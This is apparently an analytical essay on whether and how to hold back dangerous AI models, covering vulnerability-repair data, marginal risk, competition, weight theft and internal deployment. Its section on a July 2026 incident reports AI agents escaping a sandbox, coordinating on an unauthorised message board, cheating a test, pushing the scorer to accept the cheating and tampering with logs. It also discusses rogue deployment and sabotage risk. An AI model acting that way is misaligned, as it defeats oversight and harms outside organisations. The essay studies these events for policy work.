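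Staged access has since become a lasting arrangement. In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into one of three levels of access for security professionals. Customers on paid plans can apply for this access (Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). A later model, Mythos 5.2, is available only to vetted defenders and life scientists (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

### What defenders found and what they repaired

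By 22 May, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and repaired 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 that members had repaired.

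Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. After the model reports a possible flaw, an outside security firm tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. Someone then writes a report for the project's maintainers, who have to design and publish a repair. Users then have to install the new version. The model sped up only the first of these steps, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

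In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) sent a security mailing list Anthropic's counts of flaws as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) had updated the counts by 2 November. They include flaws of every severity found by all Claude models, including Mythos Preview.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
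| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of repaired flaws doubled. Over those months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if they received no new reports. Anthropic had also collected almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

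These figures probably make the repairs look slower than they were. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sent more than half of them without an outside check. Anthropic also pointed out in May that many of its reports were recent, so maintainers were still within the customary 90 days. By November, the older reports had passed that limit.

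The quality of the findings is also in dispute. When outside firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's public records about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The dashboard also showed 421 repairs, but the detailed ledger showed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check these discrepancies.

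The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project a public relations success and denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. This denial is hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, and Mozilla's results improved greatly when it changed models. Schneier's complaint that outsiders must take much of the data on trust is stronger, because Anthropic withholds the details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic has good reason to withhold them, but a panel relying on such data would need confidential access to the records.

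### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That forecast covered companies in general, which might keep their weights private, so it does not directly contradict the other two figures.

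An estimate of the average lag is not enough to predict how long a particular head start will last. Epoch AI's figure concerns general ability, and a model can match another on most tests but still be worse at long, complicated attacks. Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. The Institute's estimate is more relevant to this danger, but test tasks are still easier than attacking an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

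Other errors could make the true head start shorter. Neither figure covers a spy agency that steals the weights or trains a similar model in secret. Attackers could also use an account on a rival's hosted service instead of waiting for open weights. A panel could use four months as a starting assumption for cyber capabilities, but should also ask what would happen if the lead lasted only one month.

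### The race between repair and spread

Suppose the owners of some systems repair half of their remaining flaws every *h* months. After a head start of *T* months, the share of flaws still open is

2^(−*T*/*h*)

If *h* is two months, a four-month head start allows two halvings and leaves 25% of the flaws open. But some flaws are in equipment that owners can't patch and have to replace, such as the controllers in a water treatment plant. If they replace half of the remaining equipment every two years, the same head start leaves 89% of those flaws open.

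The Glasswing data allow a rough estimate of how quickly reported flaws in open-source software are repaired. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws were not known to be repaired. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws over the next five months or so. Even if all 532 were among the original 1,499, 65% of those would still be open, so halving the backlog would take at least eight and a half months. The real figure could be lower if some repairs were unannounced or some reports were false alarms.

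| Head start | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 8.5 months | Half replaced every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% open | 85% open | 94% open |
| 4 months | 25% | 72% | 89% |
| 7 months | 9% | 57% | 82% |
| 12 months | 2% | 38% | 71% |

Doubling the speed of repairs has the same effect as doubling the length of the head start. More money and staff can speed up repairs, but a developer cannot stop its rivals from catching up.

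The table understates the remaining exposure because a published repair protects only those who install it. If users take a month to install half of the outstanding updates, 44% of the original exposure remains after four months instead of 25%, even with the fast repairs in the first column. An update can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

An attacker may also need only one flaw. Suppose a hospital's software has 20 serious flaws, each with a 25% chance of still being open after four months. The chance that at least one is open is 99.7%. If repairs continue at the same fast rate for a year, that chance falls to about 27%. Fixing three-quarters of the flaws may therefore do little if a single one is enough to get in, but it helps much more if an attack must combine several flaws, as the one on Linux did.

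Before it decides on a delay, a panel should therefore ask how long the slowest important repairs will take. A four-month delay could make a real difference to a browser whose maker repairs flaws quickly and updates it automatically. It would barely help a water company with 20-year-old controllers, which might do better to disconnect them from the internet.

### Who gets to go first

An obvious objection to staged access is that it protects the powerful first. Nearly all of Glasswing's launch partners were large American companies. The June expansion reached further, but of the seven countries that Free Press Journal names, only India is not rich. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times as many as had access.

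One reply is that a small group of well-chosen defenders can protect many people outside the group, because software makers are often best placed to fix flaws in their own products. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a school in Malawi that installs the update gets the same protection as a bank in New York. Anthropic chose many of the new members on this basis, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

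But this reply applies only to shared software that its makers still maintain. A clinic may depend on a booking system that a local programmer wrote ten years ago, or on phones that no longer receive updates. Suppose the early group is responsible for 40% of all exploitable flaws and repairs three-quarters of its share. The other 60% stay unrepaired, so 70% of all the flaws are still open when the head start ends. If the group were responsible for 80% of the flaws and repaired the same fraction, 40% would still be open.

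Admitting more organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each member has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one leak in four months is 18% with 50 members and 55% with 200. With 200,000 members, there would be about 200 leaks a month. Staged access on that scale would differ little from a general release with identity checks, so developers would again have to rely mainly on safeguards and monitoring. They can reduce the risk by giving most defenders a less dangerous version and only a few the full capability.

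Organisations with few staff may need engineers rather than access. A small water company given Mythos Preview might find 300 flaws and have nobody to fix them. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments pay for engineers to work inside such organisations, which include rural electricity suppliers, school districts and regional hospitals. That would reduce the inequality more than adding them to a list of approved users.

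### The power of early users

Early access can also give its holders power over others. A company could look for flaws in a competitor's product, and a government could keep the flaws it finds for spying instead of reporting them. Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Both abuses are possibilities, not accounts of what Glasswing's members did, but a panel would have to guard against them in any scheme that gives a dangerous tool to only a few users.

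A developer that hosts the model can limit members to using it on their own systems and open-source code, and can check that they comply. Members can also agree to report flaws in other people's software by a fixed date. Such rules are harder to enforce against an intelligence agency, which will not want a private company to watch its work.

The developer gains power too, since it chooses the members and accumulates knowledge of flaws in other people's software. As a partial check, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the details have not changed. This can show that the company knew about a flaw, but not that it told the maintainers promptly. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

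A body other than the developer could choose the early users. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be the best place for work on Glasswing's scale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions for each level of access, and that an international standards body coordinate them. Under either arrangement, the company selling the model would not choose who gets early access, although a national body might still favour its own country's companies.

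### When defenders do not use the time

Another objection is that defenders will waste the delay. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three cybersecurity organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them. The open-source figures give this some support, since maintainers fell further behind while they had help from one of the best models in the world.

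Failing to use the time to repair known flaws can even make matters worse. If Anthropic's records of confirmed but unrepaired flaws leaked, attackers would get thousands of them without needing a capable model to find them. Finding flaws much faster than people can repair them is therefore a doubtful use of a head start, and Anthropic has said it intends to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

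Other results show that defenders can act quickly when they control their own code and have staff to work on it. In three weeks, business customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own software and did not have to coordinate with volunteers. These results also show that defenders can repair some flaws without access to the newest, restricted model.

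A panel could make the time more useful by setting a deadline. If Larkfield's panel announced that Wren would go on sale in six months unless it found good reason to wait, hospitals would have a date to plan around. The custom of publishing flaws after 90 days puts pressure on software makers in the same way. But a deadline will not help volunteers who already work every evening, and they may need paid colleagues.

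Anthropic initially offered up to $100 million in free use of the model but only $4 million in donations. It later promised another $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software, among other work (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits can pay for a model to draft repairs, but people still have to check that those repairs don't break anything.

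### Resilience as an alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should put most of their effort into making society more resilient (better able to withstand and recover from harm) and should be wary of restricting access to AI. They doubt that restrictions can last, because the knowledge and computing power needed to build a given model become easier to get. They also think restrictions can make society more fragile by concentrating AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. Resilience helps against attacks from any source, including people who don't use AI.

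They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in important work, even when its abilities improve quickly, because people have to change their habits, rules and procedures. They are therefore less worried about timing, since society would have decades to adapt to many of AI's effects. They also note that defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers do, so better tools need not favour attackers.

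Some of Glasswing's results fit this argument well. Mozilla's repairs will protect Firefox users whatever model an attacker has, even after every rival has caught up. But criminals can adopt a new model much faster than hospitals can, because they don't need a procurement committee's approval or proof that the tool is safe for patients. Slow adoption by institutions may therefore give society more time to deal with job losses but leave it less protected against cyberattacks.

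Restricting access to a model can sometimes make society less resilient. Officials who think they have contained a dangerous model may stop paying for repairs. Strict access rules can also keep out people who would improve resilience, as when Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face during July's attack. If a restriction keeps out most defenders while attackers use a comparable open-weight model, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is correct and the restriction should end.

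In other cases, restrictions on models and spending on resilience depend on each other. Anthropic's policy framework proposes duties for developers and options for blocking dangerous models, alongside public spending on resilience. It notes that the most important defences, including disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure, take years to build. For cyberattacks, it recommends a reserve of electrical and water-control equipment that is slow to replace, and a national agency that can handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as today and deal with each one within a week. A company that sells cyber tools may benefit from some of this spending, but most of it would also help against attackers who never use that company's models.

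Most of these measures would take longer than a typical lead, which might last four to seven months. A government that starts them only when a dangerous model appears will still be unprepared when attackers get it. If it starts years earlier, a few months' delay could be enough to repair the particular flaws the new model finds, just as a vaccine for a new virus can be ready much sooner if the factories already exist.

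## Rivals, copies and internal use: when holding a model back changes little

Refusing to release a model protects people only if it keeps a dangerous capability away from those who would misuse it. Refusal may achieve little if a rival already sells an equally capable model, or if a thief has copied the weights. It also does not prevent damage the model causes while its developer uses it internally. How much time a refusal gains therefore depends on what would happen without the release.

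### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, the extra risk that a release creates. They designed the steps for open-weight models and tried them on the automated search for software flaws:

1. Identify the threat. Individual hackers, small groups and governments could all use a model to find flaws to attack.
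2. Estimate the existing risk. Attackers already had automated tools, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with them all.
3. List the existing defences. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't give an attacker full control.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. The researchers knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model. A hosted model was not clearly safer, because its developer would struggle to tell attackers from defenders.
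5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders could use the new models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The researchers assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but that conclusion depends on the assumptions in the last step. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models found open-source flaws much faster than maintainers repaired them. If a developer published the weights of a model like Mythos Preview today, attackers would gain much more than they would have in 2024.

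Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. They acknowledged that their method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. The method can help a panel estimate how much harm a refusal would prevent, but the panel still has to decide whether preventing that harm justifies giving up the release's benefits.

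### When the baseline rises with every release

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer. Suppose the chance of an attack that disables hospitals across a country is 2% a year, and a panel approves any release that adds less than half a percentage point to the risk from models already available. If the panel reviews twenty models in turn and each adds 0.4 points, it approves them all, and the yearly risk rises to 10%.

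| Releases so far | Yearly chance of an attack | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | – | – |
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 4% | 0.4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 6% | 0.4 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 10% | 0.4 points | 8 points |

The panel approves every model, and the risk rises fivefold. It would have refused the second model if it had compared each one with the world before any of them existed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem and finds that AI developers don't consistently say which kind of baseline they use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline, whereas some AI developers compare their models with their competitors' models.

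Developers can also exploit a baseline that moves with each release. A company whose new model would add 1.2 points of risk could instead release three versions that add 0.4 points each. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on an online forum, makes this criticism and adds that total risk rises faster when more companies release models this way. If ten companies each add 1% a month, risk rises by about 10% a month.

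In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a reader replied that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each company's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. The post's author disagreed, and the share can be smaller. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is 99.2%. Without one of them it would still be 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, despite its own 80% chance.

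Supporters of a rising baseline can answer that it correctly measures what a refusal would achieve. Refusing the twentieth model in the table would lower the risk from 10% to 9.6%, not back to 2%. It would also penalize one company for an increase that others mostly caused.

This answer is strongest when the earlier models are open-weight, because nobody can recall them. A hosted model is a less reliable baseline because its developer may withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models in June. If a panel lets one company publish weights because a rival already hosts a similar model, it would turn a temporary risk into a permanent one.

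The total risk can also fall. If hospitals fixed enough flaws between releases to remove 0.4 points each time, the total would stay close to 2%. A panel should therefore remeasure the total from time to time instead of adding up old estimates.

The panel needs to know both the risk from the latest release, which shows how much a refusal would prevent, and the total risk, which shows when the whole sector has to stop adding to it. For example, the panel could cap the total at 4% and, after the fifth release, approve no model that adds risk until defenders have brought the total down. Both figures should be in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same percentage rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, such as heart attacks, than when it is rare, such as shark attacks.

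### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Other developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can retrain the model first. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it.

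The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained the model until it refused almost nothing, which did not make it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as they could make it at biology, and another at cyberattacks. OpenAI kept these versions private.

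According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities. In biology, a "High" model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

It answered no to both questions. The retrained model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the High level, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. It also scored below o3 in the cyber tests, where none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, in SecureBio's tests. Another open-weight model already did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's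 biology tests.

The study probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and so underestimated what attackers could do with the other models. But it may also have understated how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, so a skilled attacker might get more out of the model.

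METR reviewed the method at OpenAI's request, and the *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI first said it judged whether a model reached that level through a holistic process, and later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share or explain the thresholds, so outsiders who saw the model's scores could not tell what score would have stopped the release.

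The terms of the review also limited what METR could find. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, but said it had not changed its conclusions.

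Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the approach as one that keeps shifting, depends on a company's internal framework and has no external oversight. It reports that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* found in February 2026 that developers still had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights.

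OpenAI's conclusion applies to a model from 2025, when every model it had tested was well below the High level in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues warned that small open-weight models might reach that level if progress continued, and that a series of releases could raise the total risk even if no single release raised it much. They recommended that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The method would still be useful for a more capable model, but a panel could not assume the same result.

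### If a rival will release anyway

Developers often argue that holding back a model is pointless if a competitor will release an equivalent one. Suppose Larkfield and a rival have equally capable models, and each must decide whether to release. The table shows the companies' earnings and the harm to the public in invented units.

| | The rival holds back | The rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield holds back | Each company earns 5. Harm: 0 | Larkfield earns 2 and the rival 8. Harm: 20 |
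| Larkfield releases | Larkfield earns 8 and the rival 2. Harm: 20 | Each company earns 3. Harm: 24 |

Larkfield earns more by releasing its model, whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. If both follow their own interests, both release, although each would earn more if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of 4 for any release would make holding back the better choice for both companies, but neither can impose it on the other.

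The table also shows that if the rival is certain to release, Larkfield can prevent only 4 of the 24 units of harm by holding back, which gives the argument from rivals its appeal. But Larkfield is rarely certain. If there is a 90% chance that the rival will release, holding back reduces the expected harm by 5.6, and Larkfield loses 1.2. If the rival needs another four months to finish its model, holding back also gives hospitals four months to make repairs.

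Holding a model back can be useful even if a rival is certain to release one immediately. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that releasing the model too would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because different models can have complementary strengths.

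Other risks depend on how many people use a model, or on how many models there are. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second model like it will expose more people to such advice. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having two roughly doubles the total chance. So the argument that a rival will release anyway applies best to misuse by well-informed attackers who already have an equally capable and less protected model. In that case a refusal would mainly inconvenience legitimate users.

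By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of these frameworks allowed the organisation to take competitors' models into account. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

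A company may find it hard to meet such conditions honestly, because it cannot fully inspect a competitor's model or safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

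Some definitions of a dangerous model exempt every company when rivals have similar models. Meta's framework treated a model as critical only if a particular threat would not occur without it. If two models could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither would meet that definition. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathed asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his illness. Each mine's owner could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five owners liable.

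### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to promise more restraint than the table would predict. The company's original Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it promised to pause development and deployment.

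Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

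*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about Anthropic's move away from hard commitments, anticipated that the change would upset people. It noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The previous version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than it looked, though breaking it would still have required a public explanation.

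In place of the promise, Anthropic said it would publish goals for improving safety and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, objects that on this timetable a report could reveal that something was risky only after the company had done it. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These could help two companies escape the prisoner's dilemma, but only if each can check what the other is doing. Otherwise each may wait for the other to go first. Anthropic changed the new policy too, revising it four times between April and July.

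Anthropic's argument is more convincing for development than for release. A developer that stops training may fall behind in research, but one that only withholds a finished model loses mainly revenue. For example, six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and continued its research. Lost revenue could still slow later research, so the difference would shrink if the company held models back for years.

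### Stolen weights

A panel can refuse to let Larkfield sell Wren, but the weights remain on Larkfield's computers, where someone might steal them. A thief would get a copy without Larkfield's monitoring and could retrain it to refuse nothing. If the chance of theft is 1% each month, it is about 11% over a year. Releasing Wren through a hosted service would not remove this danger, but someone who steals an unreleased model also gets a tool that most defenders do not have.

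The Anthropic policy recommends stronger security for models that could do more damage. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should at least guard its weights against opportunistic theft. If the model could help expert teams create far deadlier weapons, or could automate the work of leading AI researchers, the developer would probably need security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That should make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. These are recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet them all.

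Any delay to general release should therefore come with conditions. The panel could require Larkfield to pass a security test before it keeps Wren unreleased for another six months. It could also give more hospitals access to Wren, so that they can use it to strengthen their defences in case it is stolen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a model that the public could not use helped carry out a real cyberattack. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models inside the company, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

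OpenAI brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent a total of six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to the LessWrong version of the report, one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

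Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents that breached Hugging Face also accessed other companies' environments, and that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

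Afterwards OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike to find out what the models had done. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's plans to strengthen its research systems, monitor the models' reasoning, improve their alignment and centralise its response to incidents. It also concludes that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In this respect, OpenAI protected outsiders less well during an internal test than it would have after a public release.

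The independent report does not examine the earlier warnings because OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A reader of the LessWrong version criticised these restrictive terms and called for investigators with the kind of access and independence that America's transport safety board has after a crash. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), called the incident "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last.

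### Where most of the risk lies

Ryan Greenblatt objected in June that most of the risk lies in internal deployment. If he is right, restricting public release would address only the smaller part of the risk. The attack on Hugging Face a month later supports him to some extent, because it harmed outsiders without any public release.

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. METR did not conclude that agents could take over a company.

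Companies also use their strongest models internally first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He notes that it may have been too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release. If models like this speed up the development of even stronger ones, restricting public release could widen the gap between the models available to the public and those companies use internally.

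*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delays can do harm, and concludes that public deployment looks good on most people's beliefs and values unless they focus narrowly on misuse over the next weeks or months. A particular concern is the concentration of power. The paper tentatively suggests that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. Wider access would at least have let more people see what the model could do.

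Whether Greenblatt is right depends on which harm is the main danger. An AI system that escapes control, or that a few people use to gain power, can do a great deal of damage before any release. But thousands of criminals who want to attack hospitals need access to the system, and the hospitals need protection in the weeks or months that follow. Restricting public release can therefore still be worthwhile against such attacks. To address loss of control or a power grab, society would also need some control over internal use.

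### A gate before internal use

The Anthropic policy contains part of such a gate. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that widely used AI systems with access to sensitive assets will not sabotage work in ways that greatly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and tested. Its risk reports must also cover internal models that pose significant extra risks, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. But a report published months later does not prevent a model from being used in the meantime.

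Other proposals would apply before release. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licensing development, and Mehta's scoring system would require stricter precautions for internal systems as their autonomy and reach increased. Governments might not always need a new law to regulate internal use, since many American and European legal texts use "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use.

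Developers constantly produce new internal versions of a model and have to run them to test them, so a panel could not spend 45 days reviewing each one. It could approve levels of permission instead. Larkfield might be free to run any version of Wren in an isolated environment that outsiders had tested, but need approval before giving it internet access, letting it change the company's code without review or using it to train another model. The approval could cover later versions until their capabilities crossed a stated threshold.

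Even a strict internal gate would have to allow some use, because tests miss things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and stronger monitoring, and then restored limited use. If a panel had banned all internal use until the tests were perfect, OpenAI might not have discovered what the tests missed. But the case supports starting with few users and little access, because OpenAI could stop the model before giving it access to more that it could damage.

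## Deciding which models to hold back

Gating either public release or internal use requires someone to tell dangerous models from safe ones. The fifth premise of the case for gating is that they can do so with tolerable error. The leading developers have already written frameworks for this. In September 2026, OpenAI used its framework to place GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber danger, and released the model two days later.

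### From evidence to a decision

Suppose a panel is considering Wren, Larkfield's invented model for finding software flaws. It could reach a decision in five steps:

1. The panel describes how the harm would happen, which specialists call a threat model. For example, a criminal gang finds a flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals share, and locks their patient records.
2. Testers find out whether Wren can do the parts of the attack that the gang couldn't manage alone. They use a version that refuses nothing, because the gang would try to get round any refusals.
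3. The panel compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that it fixed in advance. The threshold might be working attacks on five out of twenty fully updated systems.
4. If Wren crosses the threshold, the panel assesses how much of this ability a criminal could still reach with Larkfield's safeguards running.
5. The panel judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

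When a model crosses a threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough, and any refusal to release the model comes only in the last step. A mistake in the first step carries through to the end, because an attack that nobody has thought of goes untested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

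### The companies' thresholds

Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, as METR describes it.

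| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps a novice make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people | Helps people with basic training make known weapons, or replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | Helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm |
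| Cyberattacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: develops attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | No separate threshold | Covered as a form of misuse |
| Automated AI research | High: equals a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: full automation | Replaces the whole research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Has its own thresholds |
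| Models that act against their developers | Under study, with no threshold yet | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Has its own thresholds |

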